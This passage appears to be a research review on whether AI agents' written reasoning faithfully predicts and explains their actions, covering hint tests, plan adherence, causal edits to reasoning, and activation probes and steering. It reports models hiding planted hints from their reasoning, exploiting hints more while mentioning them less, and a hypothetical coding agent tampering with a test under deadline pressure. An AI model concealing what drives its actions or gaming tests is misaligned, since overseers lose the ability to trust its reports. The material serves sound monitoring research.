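Agents that operate a phone usually write some reasoning about a screenshot and then tap, swipe or type. If they don't tag their decision, researchers have to infer which action the reasoning implies. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, gave this job to another model, which saw the reasoning, the screenshot and any earlier history. They then compared both the implied action and the agent's actual action with the correct one:

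| | Agent's action is correct | Agent's action is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning implies the correct action | Both right | Execution gap |
| Reasoning implies another action | Reasoning gap | Both wrong |

In tests of three families of phone agents on three collections of tasks, execution gaps were more common than reasoning gaps. Larger models had smaller gaps overall, but even the largest had sizeable execution gaps. A user who approves a payment because the agent's reasoning looks right could therefore be approving a tap on the wrong button.

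This design measures something slightly different from legibility. If the reasoning implies tapping "Cancel", the agent taps "Back", and the correct button is "Confirm", the case counts as "both wrong", although the tap would surprise a reader. The two gaps therefore leave out some surprises, and they may also include false ones. If the reasoning is vague, the interpreting model may work out the correct action from the screenshot, and the agent's wrong tap then looks like a failure to carry out sound reasoning. Dong and colleagues checked the interpreting model against human labels but kept only cases on which two people agreed, so its accuracy on unclear reasoning is unknown.

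*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) compares the action implied by an agent's reasoning with the action it takes, using votes by several models to decide what the reasoning implies. The agent's action was correct 73.7% of the time when the two matched and 18.3% of the time when they didn't. Of 108 sampled mismatches, 66 involved the wrong type of action and 40 the wrong target on the screen. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning even for someone who doesn't know the right action, though difficult screens may cause both mismatches and errors.

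The rarer real mismatches are, the larger the share of such a check's warnings that will be false. One interpreting model in this study was right about 88% of the time when it voted alone. If it were equally accurate on matches and mismatches, and 5 of every 100 actions were real mismatches, it would flag an average of 4.4 of those 5 and also 11.4 of the 95 consistent actions. Nearly three in four warnings would then be false. Combining several models' votes improved accuracy, but any interpreter that makes errors will have the same problem when real mismatches are rare.

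### Plans for a whole task

A plan covers many actions, and the agent sees new information between them. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three open models write a plan for each task and then work through the task in an ordinary agent loop, with the plan in the prompt. A program matched the plan's steps to the agent's actions and counted the plan as followed only if every step it could score appeared in the declared order. The agent could take extra actions between steps.

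| Tasks | All plans kept | Plans of 4–5 steps | Plans of 6–7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household chores (ALFWorld) | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% |
| Web navigation (Mind2Web) | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% |
| Tasks on working websites (WebArena) | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% |

Each range runs from the lowest of the three models' figures to the highest. The paper's summary gives 22% to 45% for the first three kinds of task, which excludes Gemma-4-26B's 12.1% on software repair. For WebArena, the paper's text gives higher figures than its table.

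An agent would keep its longer plans less often even if it followed each step equally reliably. On household chores, DeepSeek-V4 kept 36.7% of its plans of four or five steps, or about an 80% chance per step. At that rate it would keep about $0.8^{6.5} \approx 23\%$ of plans with six or seven steps. It kept 21.4%, so the extra steps alone explain most of its lower score on longer plans. The same calculation gives 36% for Gemma, but Gemma kept only 4.8%, so it seems to have followed each step less reliably when the plan was longer.

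Agents often complete a task without keeping to their plan. DeepSeek-V4 completed 48% of the household tasks but kept only 27% of its plans, so in at least 21 of every 100 runs it succeeded without following its plan. Some departures are sensible. An agent that plans to look for a cup in the drawer, the cupboard and the fridge has no reason to check the other two if it finds the cup in the drawer. People may also disagree about whether an agent kept its plan. Two annotators judged 100 of the household runs, and their agreement had a kappa of only 0.35. The program's agreement with each annotator was similar, at 0.31 and 0.34, so the rates in the table are rough.

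For a collaborator, it matters more whether the agent announced the change. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) describes how a model can grade an agent's adherence to its plan, including a separate check of whether the agent followed a revised plan. If the shop's agent writes "the receipt test also depends on this function, so I will change my plan", the developer can update her prediction, but if it skips a step without saying so, she continues to rely on the old plan. A score that compares actions only with the original plan doesn't distinguish between these cases.

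In many coding tools, the plan comes from the prompt instead. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets language models repair software, with four models and eight versions of the instructions. The standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, repair the code, and validate the repair with the new tests. Their overall score combines the share of phases the agent carried out, the share in the right order, and a penalty for phases outside the plan:

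$$\text{compliance} = (\text{phases} \times \text{order} \times \text{fidelity})^{1/3}$$

Suppose the shop's agent opens `billing.py`, moves the rounding, runs the existing tests and finishes. It carried out two of the four phases, in the right order, so the first two scores are both 0.5. Running existing tests isn't in the standard plan, which lowers the fidelity score. That score is the number of phases in the plan (four) divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run combined (five), or $4/5 = 0.8$. The agent's compliance is $(0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.8)^{1/3} \approx 0.58$.

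The models often kept to their usual behavior instead of following the instructions. Devstral-small tended to write the test that reproduces the bug before the repair, even when the prompt told it to write the test afterwards. Most of its runs still followed the standard sequence when the prompt contained no plan. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproducing test on easier problems and followed the plan more closely on harder ones. A developer who had watched several runs might therefore predict the next phase better than someone who had only read the instructions.

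Those habits may not carry over to new work. Average compliance was 13% lower on a harder set of problems, although that comparison used only 31 tasks. Repeating the plan every five steps raised success for all four models, which fits the idea that a plan loses influence as a run gets longer.

### Stated values and chosen actions

A general statement such as "I value honesty" is compatible with many more actions than a plan is. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, tested seven models on 56 values in 132 scenarios, each combining a country with a topic such as work or health. Each model rated how far it agreed with a value and, in a separate task, chose between two written actions, one that expressed the value and one that opposed it. The rating and the choice contradicted each other in 14.3% to 19.2% of the 7,392 pairs, depending on the model.

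Agreement of over 80% sounds high, but the models favoured most values in both tasks. A reader could therefore do well by always predicting the action that expressed the value. Shen and colleagues also report an F1 score, which leaves out the pairs in which the model favoured the value both times. If $B$ is the number of pairs in which it opposed the value both times and $M$ is the number of contradictions, then

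$$F_1 = \frac{2B}{2B + M}$$

For GPT-4o-mini, $F_1 = 0.564$ and $M = 1{,}144$, so $B$ is about 740. The model also chose the opposing action in 415 pairs where it had agreed with the value, for a total of about 1,155. Always predicting the action that supports the value would have been right 84.4% of the time, compared with 84.5% for predicting from the model's stated values, so the statements barely improved prediction. For GPT-3.5-turbo, always predicting the supporting action would have been right about 97% of the time, compared with about 81% for using the stated values, so a reader would have predicted much better by ignoring them.

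Some of the contradictions may arise because the written actions don't clearly express the values they are meant to. In one scenario about work in India, a model disagreed with the value of "social power" but chose to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines. The dataset treats this as an expression of social power, but many people would call it ordinary management. Annotators judged 88% of a sample of the actions to be correct, so doubtful ones could account for much of a 14% to 19% gap. As with the extraction error in poker, the result depends on someone else's reading of what the words imply.

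*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested written advice instead of a choice between two actions. Models stated which of ten values they would encourage when advising someone, then gave advice either directly or after four steps of reasoning. GPT-4o's score for agreement between its stated values and its advice was 0.45 without reasoning and 0.42 with it, compared with about 0.3 for random labels. Reasoning also lowered agreement for Llama and Qwen models, but raised it slightly for Gemini-3-Flash, from 0.48 to 0.50.

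These scores may overstate the gap, because advice that doesn't mention a value counts as neutral towards it, and a short answer about a problem at work can hardly address ten values. Still, GPT-4o often mentioned values such as achievement and power in its reasoning and then left them out of its advice. A consideration in an agent's reasoning may therefore have no visible effect on what it does.

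### Knowing that a tool is needed

Whether an agent needs a tool for a task is a more concrete question, with a clearer right answer. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 1,076 tasks. In one setting, the model listed the tools it would need but could not use them. In another, it worked on the task with tools available. Some tasks required outside tools, such as looking up today's weather. Others, such as translation or summarising, required none, and the rest were mixed.

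The table shows how often a model named exactly the right tools, or correctly said that it needed none, but then acted wrongly:

| Model | Tools required | Mixed | No tools required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.4% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 20.7% | 73.6% | 38.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 6.1% | 13.4% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 43.9% | 3.8% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 4.3% | 4.2% | 19.9% |

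A low figure isn't necessarily good. GPT-4o's 4.9% on mixed tasks is low because both its judgement and its actions were wrong on 89.4% of them. Reasoning helped Qwen3-235B call the tools it had correctly said it needed. On tasks that required no tools, its judgements were more often right with reasoning, but it frequently called a tool anyway.

Li and colleagues' figures for tasks that required no tools can be used to calculate how well a model's judgement about needing a tool predicts its later behaviour, whether or not the judgement is right. GPT-4o made no tool calls in 60% of the tasks where it had said it needed none, and in 42% of those where it had said it needed one, so its statements were somewhat informative. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 18% and 40%, so it called tools more often after saying it needed none than after saying it needed one. Failed calls may explain part of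 this result, since Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 often wrote its tool calls as plain text that the system couldn't execute.

In the poker study, the model's stated decision was one line above its action. In the studies of values and tools, the statement came from a separate conversation, so the model had no record of it when it acted. A mismatch in those studies shows that the model responds differently to two prompts, not that it disregarded a commitment it could see. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) found another kind of gap in strategic games, between a model's moves and the beliefs they decoded from its internal activity.

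General statements also conflict in practice. An agent that values both thoroughness and speed has to trade some of one for the other, and the developer can't tell from either statement which it will choose. She would learn more by asking about the specific case, such as "will you change the receipt test if it fails?", and keeping the answer in the agent's context. None of these studies tested whether doing this would make the answer more reliable several steps later.

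### Making the stated decision checkable

Wang recommends that researchers ask for an explicit decision that a program can read, instead of inferring it from free text. The same practice could help a supervisor. Before each action, the shop's agent could write a line that names the file it will change, whether that file contains the function or a test, and the effect it expects. A program could compare the line with the command and hold the command back if the two don't match. If the agent announced a change to `billing.py` and then tried to edit the test file, the developer would learn of the mismatch before the file changed.

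The tag needs more detail than "EDIT" for the comparison to catch tampering. The system also needs a rule for missing tags, because DeepSeek-Reasoner gave no usable tag in 38% of its responses in the poker study. Holding back every untagged command would be safe but might interrupt the agent often.

A correct tag doesn't guarantee that the decision follows from the reasoning. Haiku tagged its call with 42% equity correctly, but the call broke the rule stated above the tag. Catching this kind of error also requires the inputs and the rule in a checkable form, which is easy for two numbers and a threshold but much harder for a judgement about how to repair a program.

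For whole plans, Oota and colleagues tried a stronger remedy, a program that gives the agent one step of its declared plan at a time. This keeps the steps in order but doesn't ensure that the agent finishes them. On household tasks, the agents completed every step in only 30% to 41% of their hierarchical plans within the allowed budget. These plans had 10 to 13 steps on average. DeepSeek-V4 repaired 44% of the software problems with hierarchical plans run this way, compared with 36% when it only had its plan in the prompt. The developer can better predict the order of work, but an agent that follows a fixed plan can't respond when a test result shows that the plan was wrong. Oota and colleagues also tested a version that revises the remaining steps after each result, but the developer would have to reread the plan whenever it changed.

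## Changing the prompt or the reasoning to see what mattered

An agent's stated reasoning can match its action without showing what caused it. To find the cause, researchers change or remove one part of the prompt or reasoning, let the model continue, and compare the result with what it did before. Suppose the developer at the online shop suspects that her agent changed a test because of a note in the project folder that the release was due at noon. She can delete the note and rerun the agent from the same point. The agent's choices are partly random, so she needs several runs with the note and several without it. If the agent changes the test in 12 of 20 runs with the note and in 3 of 20 without it, the note very probably made the change more likely. She can then check whether the agent's reasoning in those 12 runs mentions the note.

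Two 2023 studies set the pattern for much of the later work. Turpin and colleagues changed the prompt, while Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed the reasoning.

### Planted hints

In a hint test, the researcher asks a model the same question twice, once without and once with a planted cue that favours a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue presumably influenced it, and the researcher checks whether the reasoning text acknowledges this. Turpin and colleagues used cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that these cues systematically changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning.

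Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) later tested two reasoning models, which are trained to write long reasoning before they answer. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

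Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged the hint most often, in 89.9% of the cases where it had switched to the hinted answer, and Seed-1.6-Flash least often, in 39.7%. The number of parameters a model used explained little of the variation in these rates.

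These rates depend heavily on how the researcher decides what counts as an acknowledgement. Young used two methods. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale phrases, and three other models judged the texts where it found none.

| What the hint says | Answers it changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and three models |
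|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag lists this as the correct answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone found this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young concludes from the Sonnet figures that models are least open about social pressure, such as an expert's opinion. But the phrase search gives the professor's hint the highest acknowledgement rate. A model might write "the professor favours B, but I will work it out myself" and then derive B. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, while a judge looking for dependence may not. Young also says that rankings stayed stable across the two methods, but Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models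 by one and seventh by the other. Even a bare mention is useful to a supervisor, because she learns from it that the cue exists and can then test its effect.

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in Young's experiment, according to the Sonnet judge, and 39% in the earlier one. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the model may have changed between the experiments. A hint test therefore doesn't give a fixed rate that a developer could apply to her agent.

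Some of the unacknowledged hints may also have had no effect. Young asked each question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, so an answer that changed for another reason could count as influenced. The sixth kind of hint added no text and only moved the target answer to the top of the list, yet 186 of 5,976 answers changed to the target. If a similar number changed by chance with the hint about the model's supposed earlier answer, they would make up more than a quarter of the 650 cases in the table's first row. Repeating each question without the hint would show how often answers change by chance.

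A developer who reads only an agent's final message will miss most of the acknowledgements. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of reasoning texts contained an acknowledgement, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this suppression, although a short answer to a multiple-choice question may simply leave out most of the reasoning.

### What an unmentioned hint proves

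Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a few sentences can't report all the many interacting parts of a model's computation. In their hint tests on three small models, the reasoning failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the answer had changed. They then replaced each of these reasoning texts with three dots. If the answer changed again, the text must have contributed to it, even though it never mentioned the hint. The answer changed again in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one.

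They also asked whether a model that omits a hint once would mention it on another attempt. They sampled 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ reasoning texts would mention the hint. With a professor's opinion as the hint, the chance for Gemma-3-4B was close to 90% at $k = 16$, while the other two models stayed below 50%. With the other two kinds of hint, extra attempts barely raised the chance.

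The 90% figure is less encouraging for someone who reads a single text. If each text mentions the hint with probability $p$, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is

$$1 - (1-p)^{16}$$

which reaches 0.9 when $p$ is only about 13%. The rate surely differs between questions, so this is a rough guide, but it shows that a model can mention a hint in one of 16 attempts nearly every time and still leave it out of most of its texts. The developer sees the one text that the agent happened to write.

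For their last argument, Zaman and Srivastava separated the part of a hint's influence that passes through the reasoning text from the part that bypasses it. They found that hints could act through texts that never mentioned them. Such omissions harm counterfactual predictions most. Suppose a model reads that a professor favours B, writes a plausible derivation of B and answers B. A reader who stops the model just before it answers will correctly predict B from the derivation. She will probably be wrong if she uses the same derivation to predict what the model would do without the professor's opinion.

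### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues changed the reasoning but not the question, partly to detect post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes when its conclusion is already settled. They cut off each piece of reasoning after each sentence in turn and had the model, a 175-billion-parameter assistant, answer from what remained. If it gave the same answer after one sentence as after five, the other four had not changed its answer.

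In a second test, they inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning and let it continue. One question said that 30% of a population owned a television and that 24% of those owners had at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67% instead of 7.2%. The model clearly used the altered reasoning here, since the figure in the question was still 24%.

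The results varied greatly between tasks. The last two columns of the table give roughly the average chance, over all the places where the researchers cut or corrupted the text, that the answer changed:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answer changed by cutting | Answer changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
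| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 59% | 63% | 11% | 20% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model already knew the answers to the easy science questions, so its reasoning had almost no effect on them. On the logic questions, its reasoning influenced the answers without improving them. Developers therefore can't tell from an agent's success rate how much its reasoning influences its actions.

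If researchers add a mistake to a model's reasoning and its answer doesn't change, the model may have ignored the reasoning, or it may have noticed the mistake and recovered, which would be a sign that it was using the reasoning carefully. Cutting the reasoning short avoids this ambiguity, but it forces the model to answer from an unfinished argument, which it would rarely do on its own.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots and found no gain in accuracy, so the model wasn't benefiting merely from the extra computation that a longer text allows. Paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original, which is evidence against the model hiding information in its choice of words. On most tasks, larger models relied less on what they wrote. The reasoning in these tests averaged four sentences and came from a model that is now several generations old. Today's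 agents write hundreds of sentences on problems they could not solve without that reasoning, so the method is more applicable to them than the specific percentages are.

Post-hoc reasoning can still be useful to a collaborator. If the shop's agent settles on moving the rounding before it writes any reasoning, and then writes arguments for that edit, its text predicts the edit well. But the arguments are a poor guide to what would change its decision.

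### Which sentence changed the next one

A developer who reads a long reasoning text usually forms an idea of which steps led to which, for example that the agent checked one thing because it had noticed another. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether such ideas are right. They took reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 primary-school maths problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model write the next sentence again. If the new sentence differed in meaning from the original, they counted the original as depending on the deleted sentence.

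They then showed the texts to 80 people with university degrees. In each of 50 questions, participants saw a target sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences, if deleted, would have changed it. Participants also saw how the changed sentence would begin. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48%. People who took longer over a question were no more likely to get it right, and those with a scientific background or more experience of AI did no better than others.

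Majority votes were more accurate but still usually wrong. At least half the participants agreed on an answer to 25 of the questions, and 40% of those answers were right, according to the paper's results section. The 42% given in the abstract must be an error, because 10 right answers out of 25 is 40% and 11 is 44%.

In one of these questions, Kylar is buying 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. DeepSeek-R1 worked out that the total was $64 and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" This depended on the opening words of its reasoning, "Okay, let's see." Without them, the model would have announced the total instead. Most participants thought it depended on the sentence that calculated the reduced price.

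Nobody could have deduced this from the meaning of the text. It also doesn't matter much for the outcome, since the model would probably have arrived at $64 either way. Levy and colleagues regenerated only the next sentence, not the final answer, and both models solved all the problems in the study. Deleting a sentence can change the wording that follows without changing the answer, so failing this test doesn't show that people can't predict answers or actions.

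The test can also make small influences look decisive, because the models always chose the most probable next word. Suppose "Wait" has a probability of 51% and "Therefore" 49%. If deleting an empty phrase swaps these probabilities, the model switches from always writing "Wait" to always writing "Therefore". Sampling many continuations would have shown "Wait" falling from 51% to 49%, which few people would call a dependency.

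In other questions, participants seem to have followed the logic but missed that the model had repeated itself. In one problem, Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which has 20. In the target sentence, the model calculates Charleston's total as 4 times 20. Most participants chose the sentence that states the ratio instead of the correct answer, "Seattle has 20 sheep." The calculation does need the ratio, but the model had repeated it just before the target sentence, so deleting the first statement changed nothing.

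Participants did worse than chance on Qwen's texts (20.9%) and better on DeepSeek's (37.8%). The two sets contained different questions, so the difference may not reflect how understandable the models are in general. The below-chance score suggests that people were following a reasonable rule that happened to give wrong answers.

The experiment does support a narrower warning. If the developer says her agent checked the receipts *because* it had noticed the rounding, she may well be wrong about the link, even if she predicted the check. This matters when she wants to change what the agent does, because she might edit the sentence that seems responsible and find that the agent carries on as before. In an agent, "Wait, is that right?" may also lead to another tool call, so something that influences the wording can sometimes influence the action too.

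### How far a reasoning step moves the outcome

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured influence on the final answer directly. They stopped a model at some point in its reasoning, let it continue 50 times, and counted how often it reached the answer it had originally given. Then they added the next reasoning step from the original text and did the same again. If $V(s)$ is the probability of reaching the original answer from the text $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is that probability after adding the reasoning step $a$, then the step's advantage is

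$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The term "advantage" comes from reinforcement learning. An advantage of zero means the model was as likely to reach its answer before the step as after it.

Their main example comes from a geometry problem, where a model twice stopped to check its work. First it wondered whether it had "made an error in the problem setup". Later it wondered whether its error was "in the coordinate assignment for point A". The first check left the probability of the final answer unchanged, so its advantage was zero. The second led the model to a wrong sign in the position of a single point and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%:

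$$A \approx 0.94 - 0.52 = 0.42$$

Du and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they describe the two sentences as indistinguishable from the text alone. The second names a specific place to look, so an experienced reader might have been more hopeful about it. But she could not have known that the mistake was there without checking the coordinates.

With only 50 continuations before and after each step, random variation is a problem: the standard error of the difference is 0.1 when the probability is near one half. The researchers therefore pooled neighbouring steps between which the probability seemed stable. They called a step consequential if there was at least a 95% chance that it had moved the probability by more than 0.1. This works well for sudden jumps, but when the probability rises gradually over several sentences, the method may wrongly attribute the whole change to one of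 them.

Consequential steps were rare. They made up 1.8% of reasoning steps in the test set for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, even without the "thinking" mode that makes it write much longer texts. In correct solutions, the steps most likely to be consequential were expressions of doubt and self-checks, although the model wrote fewer of them than in thinking mode. In wrong solutions, the most likely was the statement of the final answer, as if the model had often made up its answer at the last moment.

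Many solutions had no turning point because the outcome was likely from the start. With thinking mode on, 61% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses stayed more likely than not to end correctly from the first step onward, compared with 24% with it off. Of the wrong answers in thinking mode, only about 12% were likely from the start, while 59% became likely gradually and 24% suddenly. A supervisor reading along would therefore often have time to notice a mistake as it developed, if she could recognise it.

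The same measure can also show what hint tests miss. The researchers gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories from people who asked whether they had behaved badly, chosen because most online readers thought they had. Without a hint, 58% of the responses contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt said that an expert thought the story's author was not in the wrong, only 15% did, and the model's verdict matched the expert's 95% of the time. One of these responses weighed the author's intentions against another person's tears for several paragraphs and mentioned the expert only near the end. The probability of its verdict was close to 100% throughout. The usual scoring might count this response as faithful because it mentions the hint, even though the deliberation that fills most of it had no effect on the verdict.

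A step with zero advantage can still be necessary. Suppose the shop's agent writes that 1.592 becomes 1.59 three times. If it would have worked this out in every rerun, the sentence has zero advantage, even though the repair depends on it. Deleting a sentence measures something different from its advantage, so a sentence can matter by one measure and not the other.

### Whether a reader can find the decisive step

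Du and colleagues next tested whether other models could find the consequential steps by reading. They asked four Qwen models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to rate how much a given step had changed the probability of the final answer. They also trained versions of these models, which they call critics, on thousands of steps whose effects had been measured. All the models saw the question, the correct answer and the complete response, including everything after the step. A developer reading during a run would not have the correct answer or the later steps.

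The untrained judges did poorly. The researchers scored them by how well their ratings ranked the consequential steps above the rest. Random ratings would score about 0.02, and perfect ones only about 0.6 because the measurements are noisy. The best judge scored 0.065 on problems from the five main collections and 0.08 on a further collection.

Training helped, but mainly where the final answer was wrong. The table shows what share of the steps that critics rated most important, the top 0.5%, really were consequential:

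| Final answer | Critics, familiar collections | Critics, new collection | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 55–60% | 55–72% | 61–62% |
| Right | 8–16% | 18–29% | 72% familiar, 56% new |

The ceiling is a conservative estimate, which is why one score exceeds it. Responses with wrong answers often contain a consequential step that simply states the answer. Critics can learn to flag such steps without understanding the argument, which may explain some of their success here. A warning at that point would also reach a supervisor very late. With right answers, larger critics were hardly better than small ones. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that the text contains little information about which step mattered.

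The developer may therefore find the reasoning easy to read but be unable to tell which part of it decided the outcome. A sentence that begins with "Wait" may change the outcome or have no effect on it, and a page of careful argument may follow a choice that was already close to certain. She may still predict the next edit correctly, but her impression of the text is weak evidence of which considerations the edit depended on. The study didn't test human readers, though, and people who know the code might do better or worse than its critics.

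### From maths problems to an agent's actions

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where a model receives no new information while it reasons. An agent reads files and test results between actions, and these may affect its next action more than anything it writes. If a test fails for an unexpected reason, the agent may drop a plan that its previous ten reasoning steps had made almost certain. Du and colleagues also used small models, because the measurement takes a lot of computation, with about 15,000 continuations for a text of 300 reasoning steps.

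The same measurement would work for an agent's next action, and it would take less compute if the researcher tested only a few points in the reasoning. Suppose the shop's agent changes the test in 4 of 20 continuations that start just before the sentence "the test file is editable", and in 14 of 20 that start just after it. The sentence then has an advantage of about $0.70 - 0.20 = 0.50$, though 20 continuations give only a rough estimate. The researcher can stop each continuation as soon as the agent issues a command, before any edit takes effect. None of these studies did this with an agent.

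During long deployments, agents encounter cues that resemble the planted hints. Many agents keep notes from earlier sessions, and a note such as "last month we changed the expected value" is much like a hint telling the model that it chose a certain answer before, which Young's models acknowledged least often, according to the Sonnet judge. Helpful cues may go unmentioned too. Young cites Cornish and Rogers's tests on logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An agent that has worked on the shop's code for months might therefore follow dozens of old notes that its reasoning never mentions. The developer could delete a note from a copy of the project and rerun the agent, as with the noon deadline, but only if she suspects that the note matters.

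## Reading decisions from a model's internal activity

Researchers can also look for an agent's decision in the numbers that the model computes as it reads and writes. If they find the decision before the model has written any reasoning, the reasoning may only justify a choice already made. How early the decision can be detected seems to depend on the task. Probes of these numbers can often predict whether a model will call a tool before it writes a word. When a model must choose whether to speak in a group conversation, the choice may become detectable only as the reasoning ends.

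### How probes and steering work

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the list has 2,880 entries. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read some fact from such a list. To build one for the shop's agent, a researcher would record the activations at many steps, just before the reasoning begins, and label each step by whether the agent went on to call a tool. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

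$$p = \sigma(w^\top x) \qquad\qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations and $w$ is the list of weights. The researcher fits the weights on some of the steps and tests them on others.

Probe studies usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen step with a tool call than to a randomly chosen step without one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC of 0.95 doesn't mean that 95% of predictions are correct. Suppose the probe gives two steps with calls 0.9 and 0.4, and two steps without calls 0.6 and 0.2. The step with the call scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. But a researcher who predicts a call whenever the score is above 0.5 gets only two of the four steps right.

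A high AUROC shows that the activations contain information correlated with the decision, but not that the model uses it. The shop's agent has read the name of the file it is working on, so its activations probably reflect whether the name contains "test". If the agent often edits test files after opening them, a probe could predict test edits from the name alone, even if the agent tampers because of the noon deadline. A program that sees only the prompt could make the same prediction. Researchers can therefore compare a probe with such a text-only baseline to see how much the activations add.

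Steering tests whether changing the activations changes the action. The researcher averages the activations over steps with a tool call, does the same for steps without one, and adds a multiple of the difference to the activations $h$ while the model runs:

$$v = \mu_{\text{call}} - \mu_{\text{no call}} \qquad\qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative one pushes it away. If the model's actions change accordingly, this direction in the activations can influence the decision. But a strong enough push in any direction might disrupt the model, so researchers also try a push of similar size in an unrelated direction.

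### Tool calls that a probe predicts before the reasoning

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used both methods on two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Their tasks came from When2Call and BFCL, two collections in which a model receives a request and a list of tools and may need to call one. Before the model wrote any reasoning, the best probe had an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and collection, and above 0.95 in three. About 5% of the way into the reasoning, the scores fell, but they returned to nearly 1 by its end.

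The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time. In the other cases, the reasoning may have changed the decision, or the early prediction may have been wrong.

The researchers then steered each model on 100 new examples in each direction. The table shows how often the decision flipped at the strongest setting:

| Model | Tasks | Tool calls suppressed | Tool calls induced |
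|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 7% to 79%, but the lowest rate at this setting is 11%. Steering along an unrelated direction, one that separates true from false statements in a logic task, flipped no decisions.

These flips are good evidence that the direction affects tool calls, but weaker evidence that the models had decided before they began to reason, because the researchers kept steering while the models wrote. On When2Call, steering induced calls from Qwen3-4B in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without. If the model had already decided before reasoning, reasoning would probably make less difference.

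In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play music. With steering, it noted the same problem, speculated about what the user might want, concluded that it should set the volume to 100, and did so.

Two other language models compared each steered response with the original and sorted the changes into six categories. Where steering had induced a call and both models agreed on the category, 156 of the 161 responses either invented support for the call or acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it. Where steering had suppressed a call, only 4 of 88 responses invented support. Most of the others hesitated at length or wavered. It may take less invention to justify doing nothing, since a need for more details can usually serve as the reason.

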